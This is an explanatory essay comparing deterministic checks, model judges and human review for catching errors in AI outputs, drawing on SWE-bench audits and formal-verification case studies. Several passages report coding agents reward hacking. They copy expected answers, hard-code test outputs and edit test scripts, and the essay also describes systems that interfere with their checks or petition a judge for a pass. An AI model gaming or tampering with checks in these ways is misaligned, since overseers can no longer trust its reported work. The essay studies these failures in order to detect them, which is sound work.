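# Matching deterministic checks, model judges and human review to the errors each can catch

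## Supervision layers and the kinds of error they face

Supervision of AI outputs means checking what an AI system produces before, or soon after, anyone relies on it. Organisations that run such systems at volume tend to combine three methods: a program applies fixed rules to every output, a second model grades the work of the first, and people read some of the outputs. The second model is usually a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text). Each method is a supervision layer, meaning a check or reviewer that can accept an output, reject it or pass the decision on. The layers differ in speed, price and the information they work from. A layer cannot detect an error unless it receives evidence of that error.

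In one example, a company that buys from hundreds of suppliers uses an AI system to read each supply contract and enter the payment terms in a database: total price, currency, instalments, the length of the payment period and the event that starts it. Accounts staff pay from the database and rarely open the contract.

### What each layer receives, returns and costs

A deterministic check is a rule that a program runs, and it always gives the same verdict on the same input. Here it receives the database record and sometimes the contract text. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) describes such checks for contracts that language models negotiate. They require that all prices and payment weeks be present, that the stated totals agree with the payments, and that the sum fit the customer's budget. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes searching the source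 document for each extracted value, by exact match, approximate match or nearness to a label. A check returns pass or fail, often with the exact location of the violation.

Such a rule takes almost no time to run. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) reports a median of about one millisecond for its rule-based validator, against 2,758 milliseconds for a language model reviewing the same diagrams of the arguments in a text. Most of the effort goes into writing the rule and keeping it up to date.

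A model judge is a learned model that grades or flags outputs. It receives the output, material to compare it with, and written instructions. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge of contract clauses. They require two answers to agree on the parties and their duties, every amount and period, "shall" as against "may", and any exception, and the judge returns "equivalent" as true or false. One of those answers is known to be correct. The company in the example has no such answer for a new contract, so its judge must compare the record with the contract itself, which is harder. Judges may also return a score or a written explanation. Each verdict requires a model call, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the same judge may score identical outputs differently on different runs. Companies accept these drawbacks because many questions have no exact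 rule. *VReAct* (2026) defines a judge as a model call that answers one question no mechanical check can answer.

In sampled human review, people examine a chosen part of the outputs. The reviewer receives the contract and the record and returns a decision, usually with reasons. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes contract reviewers who record whether a clause breaks company policy, which words break it, and why. Outputs are sampled because reading a contract carefully takes minutes of a qualified person's time, and records outside the sample get no human verdict. But a reviewer can go beyond the file by telephoning the purchasing department, looking up last year's contract, or objecting that the instructions make no sense. How much of this happens depends on arrangements that are often vague. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of accountability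 for language models, criticize writers for invoking human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

### Misses, false alarms and escalation

A miss is an error that a layer accepts, and a false alarm is a correct output that it rejects. The catch rate is the share of errors of a given class that a layer detects. If 20 records name the wrong starting event for the payment period and the judge rejects 17 of them, it misses 3 and its catch rate for that class is 85 per cent.

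Catch rates are given for a particular class of error because an overall rate depends on the mix of errors in the batch as well as on the check. Suppose a layer catches every arithmetic error and no errors of meaning. It catches 90 per cent of the errors in a batch with 90 arithmetic errors and 10 errors of meaning, but only 10 per cent if those proportions are reversed.

Where a layer produces a score and somebody has to choose the cut-off, a stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, reference documents support three of the four claims in an answer, so the answer scores 0.75. It goes to review if the threshold is 0.85 but passes if the threshold is 0.70. Changing the threshold doesn't make the judge any better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

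Escalation is a verdict that passes the decision to a person instead of accepting or rejecting. If the payment clause refers to an annex that is missing from the file, escalation is the sensible verdict because there is no basis for accepting or rejecting. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) handles such cases by using four verdicts instead of two: supported, not supported, insufficient documentation, and not evaluable. "Insufficient documentation" means that staff should look for a missing paper, while "not evaluable" means that the problem is in the check, because the rules or the assessment were not reliably available. A plain rejection would hide that difference. Escalation stops an error only if the person recognises it.

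### Six failure classes

A failure class is a group of errors that require the same kind of information to detect. Bąba and Chudziak sort the properties of their argument diagrams in a similar way, into those that follow from the diagram's form, those that follow from the formal logic behind it, and those that need judgement about language. The six classes below extend that idea to faults in the specification (the written requirements for an output), patterns across outputs, and tampering.

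Class 1 errors break a required format or an explicit rule. For example, a record may lack a currency, or list three instalments of 30,000 with a total of 120,000. A checker needs only the output and the rule to catch these errors.

Class 2 is wrong behaviour that appears only when somebody runs the output or compares it with another. For example, the record looks sound, but the payment program schedules the same instalment twice when it loads the record, or the system reads the same contract again and returns a different payment period. In software, the standard case is a program that starts without an error but computes the wrong result. Bąba and Chudziak propose a comparable test for argument diagrams, in which a solver works out which claims survive the attacks on them. The test may show that a diagram with plausible links defeats its own main claim.

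Class 3 errors are wrong meanings in well-formed output. For example, a contract gives the buyer 30 days from acceptance of the goods, but the record gives 30 days from the invoice. Every field is filled, and the number 30 appears in the contract. According to *Time as Structure* (2026), a paper on dates in legal documents, the lengths of periods are nearly always right, and the remaining failures concern the event a period runs from or the identity of the thing it refers to. A checker can detect such an error only if it has the source and understands it.

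Class 4 is an output that meets a mistaken specification. The company's instructions ask for the price before tax, and accounts staff pay that figure as it stands, so each payment is too small even though each record follows the instructions. The specification may also omit a necessary rule. In one diagram format that Bąba and Chudziak used, a field accepted any text because nobody had listed the permitted values, so neither the program nor the model reviewer had grounds to object. Reference answers can be wrong too. Wahi describes a loading fault that reversed some reviewers' decisions, so that a system's correct finding counted as an error. The same problem can affect mathematical proofs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) cites a method in which an exact proof checker verifies steps whose theorem statements a language model has written, so a flawless proof may establish the wrong statement.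 To catch errors in this class, a checker needs to know what the specification was for.

Class 5 is a pattern that has a single cause and is visible only across many outputs. Suppose the system picks the earlier date whenever a clause is ambiguous. A reviewer who sees one such record will find the choice defensible, but across 400 contracts the company routinely pays early, though nobody decided that it should. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds shared causes by analyzing the results of nine other checks together. In one case, it traced a set of violations to a single wrong field name. Each field-name error also broke a rule on its own, so these errors belong to class 1 as well, but their common cause is visible only when the results are compared.

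Class 6 is interference with the check. A system with access to the folder of expected answers can copy them, as agents did in Wahi's account. A system could also alter a test or use its output to ask the judge for a pass. The output may then look perfect, but the evidence is in the record of what the system did and in the state of the checking equipment.

Errors about the same thing can belong to different classes. A wrong price belongs to class 1 if the instalments contradict it, to class 3 if the system took it from the wrong clause, and to class 4 if the instructions named the wrong clause. Errors can also change class when people write down more of what they want. If somebody had listed the permitted values for that open text field, a bad value would have been a class 1 error, and a program could have found it. Mulian and colleagues, for example, use a model judge to decide whether an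 output has the structure that the system's instructions describe. A program could decide this if the same description existed in machine-readable form.

### Which layer can detect which class

The table lists each supervision layer against each class of error. "Yes" means the layer can in principle have the information it needs, though it may not use that information well.

| Failure class | Information needed | Deterministic check | Model judge | Sampled human review |
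|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Broken form or explicit rule | The output and the rule | Yes, on every output | Yes, without a guarantee | Yes, within the sample |
| 2. Wrong behaviour | A run of the output, or a second output | Yes, if an expected result exists | Partly; more if it can run the output | Partly; more if the reviewer runs the output |
| 3. Wrong meaning | The source and an understanding of it | No, unless a rule can stand in for the meaning | Yes | Yes, within the sample |
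| 4. Mistaken specification | The purpose of the specification | No | Only if its instructions include the purpose | Yes, if the reviewer knows the purpose |
| 5. Pattern across outputs | Many outputs side by side | Partly, for features that somebody chose to count | Partly, if it reads many outputs together | Partly, if one person sees enough related cases |
| 6. Interference with the check | A log of actions, and checks beyond the system's reach | Partly, through access rules and planted cases | Partly, but the interference may target the judge | Partly, if the reviewer sees the log |

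This is a hypothesis, and evidence could contradict it in two ways. A layer may have everything it needs and still miss most errors of a class, as a tired reviewer might with wrong meanings. A clever rule may also catch errors that seemed to require understanding. The entries for human review of class 4 are especially fragile because they assume a reviewer who knows what the database is for. Even that reviewer loses the advantage over the judge if given the same written instructions and asked only whether the record follows them.

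### Reason's model of aligned holes

The case for using several layers at once usually rests on an analogy from accident research. In *Human error* (2000), an essay on medical mishaps, the psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. These defences include engineered ones such as alarms, as well as people and procedures. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

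Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures build in and that can lie dormant for years. In the contract example, an accounts clerk who approves a record without properly checking it commits an active failure, while the instruction to record prices before tax is a latent condition.

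AI developers have adopted the same idea under the name "defence in depth", as the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) notes. An extra layer helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who identifies 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, 6 per cent of hazards (0.2 × 0.3) get past both. If the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, 20 per cent get past both, and the assistant adds nothing. If they never miss the same hazard, none get past both. The two accuracy figures alone therefore can't show how much the assistant helps.

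More layers do not remove the condition. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, take ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. Independent failures would bring the chance of total failure down to one in ten billion, and perfectly correlated failures would leave it at one in ten. Real arrangements lie somewhere between, and *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which concerns protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the two parts. Let $q_{cc}$ be the probability that a common cause defeats both of two barriers, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be their independent failure probabilities when no common cause is at work. The probability that both fail is then

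$$q_{\text{both}} = q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2$$

With $q_1$ and $q_2$ at 0.1 and no common cause, both barriers fail together 1 per cent of the time. A common cause with a probability of 0.02 raises that to almost 3 per cent and accounts for about two thirds of the joint failures. Barriers that depend on different signals or technologies are less exposed to common causes, but using different methods does not guarantee that they fail independently.

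Critics have raised the same point. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) places the Swiss cheese model among older ideas that treat failure as random. This is unfair to Reason, who wrote in the same essay that mishaps are far from random and tend to recur in patterns, but it is a fairer criticism of his drawing. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, compares successive versions of the drawing and observes that the well-known 2000 version appears to leave out the causal pathways shown in an earlier one. Anyone combining supervision layers needs to trace those pathways. If a scanner drops the last page of a contract, the rule, the judge and the reviewer may all work from the same incomplete text and miss an amendment on that page. How often real layers miss the same errors has to be measured, using outputs whose errors are already known.

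## Deterministic checks and the limits of a written rule

A deterministic check that misses an error once will miss it every time. Which errors it misses depends on what it inspects and how closely its rule matches what people want. Common types range roughly from checks on a single field to proofs that cover everything a program could do.

### What each type of check inspects

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must contain and the type of value each may hold. In the contract example, a schema check rejects a record whose total price is the phrase "thirty thousand" instead of a number. But it accepts 3,000 where the contract has 30,000, because 3,000 is also a number.

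Arithmetic and cross-field checks test whether values in the same data agree with one another. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes such rules for the European Train Control System, a railway signalling system. One rule requires two balises (transponders fixed to the track that send information to trains) to be at least 5 metres apart if they are in the same group and on the same stretch of track. Another checks that the number of sections in a movement authority (a train's permission to proceed) matches the number declared. But if both balise positions are wrong by the same 40 metres, the distance between them is still correct and the spacing rule accepts them.

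A lookup checks whether a value appears in a register of valid ones. The railway software does not load data in which a balise refers to a stretch of track that does not exist. A reference to the wrong stretch passes as long as that stretch exists. Similarly, in the contract example, a lookup would accept a supplier number that is in the register but belongs to a sister company.

A unit test runs a small part of a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A test with a three-instalment contract will catch the error if the payment program schedules one instalment twice. It doesn't check single-payment contracts, which need their own test. A coding agent with permission to edit a test can also make it pass without fixing the program.

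Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover branches that no test reaches. It can find a variable that the program uses before giving it a value. But it finds no error when the program adds tax to a price that already includes tax, because the code itself is valid.

An AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, leaves its results in databases and files. A final-state check inspects these after the agent has finished. If the agent reports that it corrected a payment date, a query can show that the old date is still there. The query won't show that the agent also deleted the supplier's payment history, unless someone also checks the history. The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it, which is one reason some developers also apply rules to each action before it runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding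 test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped one coding test from its rankings after finding that some models had copied correct solutions from the projects' stored histories instead of solving the problems themselves.

A formal proof demonstrates that a program has a stated property for every possible input, and a second program, the proof checker, verifies each step. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* examines a data compression library written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the library's main theorems covers every sequence of bytes $x$ smaller than one gigabyte:

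$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

The proof shows that every input in that range comes back unaltered, which no number of unit tests could show. But it cannot detect a missing requirement. For example, the theorem alone would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged and compress nothing.

A pass on any type of check covers only the requirements that somebody has turned into rules. Lecomte and Germain drew 147 rules from the published railway specifications and found that only 43 could be checked from their model of the track. Of the others, 45 require decoding the messages that balises send, 30 require simulating the equipment on the train, 19 require knowledge of operating procedures, and 10 require inspecting how the messages are encoded. When they wrote, they had formalised 22 of the 43.

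A written rule may have nothing to check. Lecomte and Germain ran 42 rules on a test track with seeded errors. The track passed 28 rules and failed seven, and each failure matched a seeded error. The remaining seven rules returned "none" because the track had no items of the kind they check. For example, a limit on loop length does not apply to a track without loops. Software that counted these results as passes would have reported 35 passes instead of 28.

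### Rules that accept wrong work

A rule is correct only relative to its specification, so it can still pass work that people would reject (a miss) or flag work they would accept (a false alarm). Moving the threshold on a score reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas rewriting a rule can reduce both, because a bad rule may require something irrelevant and also omit something essential.

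Coding benchmarks provide good measurements of both, because programmers have rechecked work that the tests had already judged. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the grading works. Each problem comes from a real report of a fault or missing feature that the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch must then pass every test in two groups, none of which the model sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken the rest of the program.

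In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project adopts. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a given patch. For its main analysis, METR sent them only patches that had passed the tests and counted all others as rejected.

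Maintainers disagree with one another, and a refusal may reflect taste. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points before it. According to METR, maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

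The adjustment is reasonable, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as about 90 per cent of the way to acceptable. But it assumes the noise affects human and AI patches equally. Some maintainers may have recognised human patches that their own project had adopted years before. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

A maintainer could reject a patch because it did not resolve the issue or contained bugs, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor, for example when the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. If a patch passes the tests without resolving the issue, the tests have missed an error they exist to detect, but they were never meant to measure quality. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed a meaningful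 part of the rejections to basic functional errors, so style alone doesn't explain the gap between passing the tests and being accepted.

The mix of failures also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, overall acceptance hardly rose, but on many problems where earlier patches had failed the tests, the new ones failed only on quality. A team that looked only at the final acceptance rate would have missed this improvement.

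The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it is unclear how much of their gaps came from weak tests and how much from a strict reviewer.

METR lists several limits. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually receive comments and revise. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025, and several generations have followed it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and it expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. The maintainers also agreed to ignore their usual requirement that a patch include its own tests, which favoured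 the models.

Despite those limits, the study shows how much a result can depend on the choice of check. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both values are extrapolated because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

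### Rules that reject right work

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that examined the opposite failure in the same benchmark. It covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 per cent of the problems.

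The most common flaw, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that required the solution to be written in one particular way. One problem requires a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that the diagrams it draws show the types programmers declare in their code. The original developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, although the problem report never mentions it. A programmer who solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests compare any results.

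In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not request. For example, one problem came from a patch to the mathematics library SymPy that resolved three separate issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

These faults had survived an earlier attempt to remove them. When OpenAI compiled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, partly to exclude tests of this kind. Such faults are probably hard to notice partly because running a test on the original patch does not reveal them. METR notes that all of the original human patches pass the tests, but the tests came with those patches. Exposing a test that is too strict requires a second correct solution that differs from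 the first.

An over-strict test can also reward memory instead of the skill it is meant to measure. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Passing the test therefore depended on having seen the answer. The consequences are worse when developers use test results as the reward in training.

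OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a collection of longer tasks, as a replacement. Within eight months the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, and in July 2026 the company published an audit of that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its software environment and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

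Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so that estimate leaves out any broken tasks among the other 445. It also combines two opposite kinds of fault. Some tasks have tests that are too strict, or instructions that omit or misstate what the tests require, while others have tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. In the engineers' review, inadequate checking was the most common label for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent-led review.

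METR's evidence on wrongly rejected work looks much more favourable to the tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that the tests had rejected, and found a valid patch for only one issue, or 3.7 per cent. OpenAI's figure of 59.4 per cent is higher mainly because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem hard to solve consistently, so faulty tests are more common among such problems. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems among the 138 it audited. If the other 362 problems in the benchmark were all sound, about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark would be faulty.

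OpenAI counted faulty problems, whereas METR counted issues where the tests rejected a good patch. These counts can differ because a patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample of 27, one case of a good patch being rejected would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 19 per cent.

### Formal proof and the statement it proves

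A unit test covers the inputs that somebody chose, while a proof covers all inputs that the theorem describes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps data consistent across several computers, which programmers often get wrong. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered. The mature systems without proofs that they examined for comparison had many such mistakes.

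They did find 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the shim layer, the mostly unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, was written as if a single read from the network would always deliver a complete request, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. Another crash occurred in code generated from the proved part, because the proof did not cover the program's memory use. Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools approve incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications.

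The CompCert compiler is a later example of the same pattern. It translates source code into machine instructions and comes with a proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and that the bugs that did appear were in the specification and in parts that developers trusted without proof.

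*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a harsher test of the compression library written in Lean. In April 2026, an AI agent ran the library about 105 million times on automatically varied inputs, a technique called fuzzing. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the part that reads archives, which no theorem covered. The same file triggered a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026) records a fix for that error.

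Developers can often find bugs in unproved code by testing it, but an error in the specification is harder to notice because the proof still succeeds. IronFleet's verified server recognised repeated requests and carried out each one only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that mechanism by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the behaviour. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but disagreed that it was a defect. They understood their chosen correctness standard as not including a guarantee against repetition, and said the application could remove duplicates itself. A company using such a server for payments might have expected that guarantee and paid an invoice twice. The disagreement was about what users needed, which a proof checker can't determine.

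The other specification error was a slip in an example program in Chapar. The program was supposed to check that a photo had arrived whenever the post announcing it was visible. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, immediately after establishing that the post contained the word "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

Fonseca and colleagues turned the IronFleet case into a general method, which they call negative testing. A tool disables small pieces of a program one at a time and reruns the verification. If the proof still succeeds without a piece that matters, the specification probably doesn't cover what that piece does. A person still has to decide whether that behaviour belongs in the specification.

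The problem becomes more pressing when AI systems also write the specifications. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) used agents to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry lists the points where a function called the Fresnel integral equals zero, in order of increasing absolute value. The agents' version instead required the real parts of these points to increase. No list can satisfy both that requirement and the theorem's other assumptions, because some of these points have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so there is no smallest real part to put first.

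Contradictory assumptions imply every conclusion, so the theorem had a valid proof and Lean accepted it. The language models that compared the translation with the source also judged it faithful. A review of the proof finally exposed the contradiction. Mei and Douglas then built a mechanical check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and retries the same proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions most likely contradict each other.

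A faithful translation is no guarantee either, because the source itself may be wrong. A statement in one existing dataset concerns functions that are smooth in the complex sense around the unit disk. It claims that a single constant $C$ limits a certain error for every point $z$ in the disk and every number of terms in a series. Mei and Douglas's numerical check, which evaluates formulas at sample points, found a counterexample in the function $e^z$. With terms up to the first power of $z$, the claim becomes

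$$|1 - (1 + z)| = |z| \le C\,|z|^2$$

Dividing by $|z|^2$ gives $C \ge 1/|z|$, which no fixed $C$ can satisfy as $z$ approaches 0. The Lean version reproduced the false claim exactly. A sound proof checker would never accept a proof of it, but a failed proof attempt does not show whether a statement is false or only hard to prove.

Mei and Douglas tested their combination of checks, which includes language models as reviewers, on 471 statements about mathematical functions. Of these, 289 were wrong, some of them deliberately altered. The combination accepted 5 of the wrong statements, while GPT-5.5 alone, in a single direct comparison with the source, accepted 28. The combination also rejected 45.1 per cent of the correct statements, against 17.6 per cent for GPT-5.5. Mei and Douglas accept this higher rate of false alarms because further agents and experts look at whatever the checks reject.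 The checks can also miss a theorem that covers a narrower range than its source. Sampling points will not reveal the error, because the formula is true at every point inside the narrower range.

The railway pipeline divides the work in the same way. Lecomte and Germain assign formal errors to the solver and departures from the intention to human reviewers. A language model drafts rules from the published specifications, and the solver checks the track data against them. Reviewers compare each rule with the clause it came from and reject it if it demands more or less than the clause does, because a faulty rule would let the same error through on every line that uses it. They also examine each violation the solver reports before anybody changes the track data, since the fault may lie in the rule. Lecomte and Germain have not yet published how many faulty rules the reviewers find, so the case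 for this arrangement rests more on its design than on results.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024), which describes the verification of a system already in commercial use, offers some evidence that careful reading of a specification is worthwhile. It reports that some safety violations existed only in the specification, while the program had bugs that verifying the specification could not find. To connect the two, the developers checked recorded runs of the program against the specification. But they first noticed many of the bugs while writing the specification and aligning it with the program, because this work forced them to read the code closely with its intended behaviour in mind.

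## What model judges catch and where they err

A model judge can attempt a careful reading of every output, which can find errors that no written rule covers. Anyone relying on a judge has to measure how often it misses real errors and how often it flags correct outputs.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

The written instructions for a judge are often called a rubric. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) includes the rubric for a judge that looks for reward hacking, which here means trying to pass a problem's tests without solving the problem. The rubric lists five forms of hacking, such as copying expected answers from the test file, and two kinds of shortcut that may be legitimate. A program adds the evidence, here the text of the problem and the agent's final code. The judge works through four questions about the code and then fills in a fixed form that records whether the code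 is a hack, whether it takes a shortcut, how confident the judge is from 0 to 1, and which passage supports the verdict. Another program can read the form and act on the verdict.

The probability a judge returns may not match how often the judge is right. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On 439 questions with two answers each, one model gave the answer it chose as better an average probability of 90 per cent, but it was right only 67 per cent of the time. A sensible threshold for that probability therefore has to be based on cases somebody has already checked.

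*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) shows that a judge can detect errors of meaning (class 3) that a program would let through. Han and colleagues took correct plans for an AI agent that handles a shop's orders and replaced one action in each with a wrong one, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer did not request. They ran each wrong action on a copy of the shop's database and kept only those that the database's rules allowed. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each action separately, given the customer's request and the history so far. It rejected 98.5 per cent of the 200 wrong actions and only one of the 31 correct ones.

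Giving a judge more evidence does not always help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) measured how many of the problems that human reviewers raised in 350 proposed code changes were also found by eight models. Given the changed lines and a short summary, the models found between 15 and 31 per cent. All eight did worse when Kumar added information about the surrounding code and the tests. He attributes the decline to attention being spread thinly over a long input, but the longest input was only about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), against 2,000 for the shortest. The added material may instead have distracted the models. The detection rates are also low partly because a model gets no credit for finding a real problem that the human reviewers did not mention.

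### Three detectors on the same coding runs

Gabor and colleagues compared model judges with two deterministic checks on the same work. They gave three coding agents ten minutes for each of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a file for the solution, most of the test cases with their expected answers, and the script that runs the tests. It could read and change all of these files, so hacking was easy.

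Nine of the problems are ambiguous, meaning the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem. One asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, a great many pairs qualify, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1, so an agent can hardly pass without copying the answer. Codex wrote expected answers into its code on four of the nine ambiguous problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Of the other 145 problems, Codex did this on one, Claude Code on three and Gemini on none.

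The first deterministic check ran the code on up to ten test cases per problem that the agent never saw. It flagged code that passed the visible tests but failed any of these held-out ones. The second check flagged any change to the test files. Five model judges also read the problem and the final code, and a person reviewed everything that any detector flagged.

Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the problem in general. One such program calculated the answer for small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones. The remaining four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three heuristic solutions that Claude Code wrote for one problem passed every visible and held-out test, because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly.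 A judge reading the code can see such a shortcut regardless of which inputs the tests use.

Gemini produced the opposite disagreement. When its first attempt to run the tests failed, it edited the test script, apparently to fix how the script handled input and output, and the edit also removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues count this as reward hacking, although the submitted solution was correct and passed the original script. The solution therefore passed the held-out tests, and a judge that received only the problem and the final code had no evidence of the edit. The file check detected the edit, but it also flagged runs in which Gemini had deleted the test files after passing the tests, which looks more like misplaced tidying than an attempt to deceive.

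On the 145 unambiguous problems, the GPT-5 judge had no known misses and one false alarm, in which it classed a legitimate solution as heuristic because the code contained an adjustable parameter. On the ambiguous problems, it had two false alarms and two misses. Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test, where the agent had added special code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected. The judge did not receive the tests, so the special code could have looked like an honest mistake.

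These error counts cover 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, in which Gabor and colleagues count 12 true positives. The judge caught all four clear hacks on unambiguous problems, but this is weak evidence, because a judge that missed half of all such hacks would still catch four in a row once in 16 tries. The researchers only spot-checked unflagged submissions, so the count may also omit hacks that every detector missed. Contest solutions are also short. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on more complex tasks had the same miss rate, 16.7 per cent, but a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

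Gabor and colleagues considered the judge so much more effective that they dropped the held-out tests when they later measured hacking in other models. But held-out tests usually cost less to run than a judge, and a model cannot influence them by writing a request for a pass into its output. Apart from Gemini's edit of the test script, no outright hack on an unambiguous problem passed all the held-out tests, so they could still serve as a first filter.

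### Why a catch rate needs a false-alarm rate

A judge that rejects every output has a catch rate of 100 per cent, so a high catch rate alone does not show that a judge can distinguish errors from correct work.

Han and colleagues study agents that draft a series of actions, such as refunds and exchanges, which a judge reviews before anything runs. Developers must decide how many actions the judge reads at a time. Reading more at once uses fewer tokens per action, because each call carries about 655 tokens of fixed instructions and background plus about 135 tokens for each action. The total is about 790 tokens per action when the judge reads one at a time and 217 when it reads eight.

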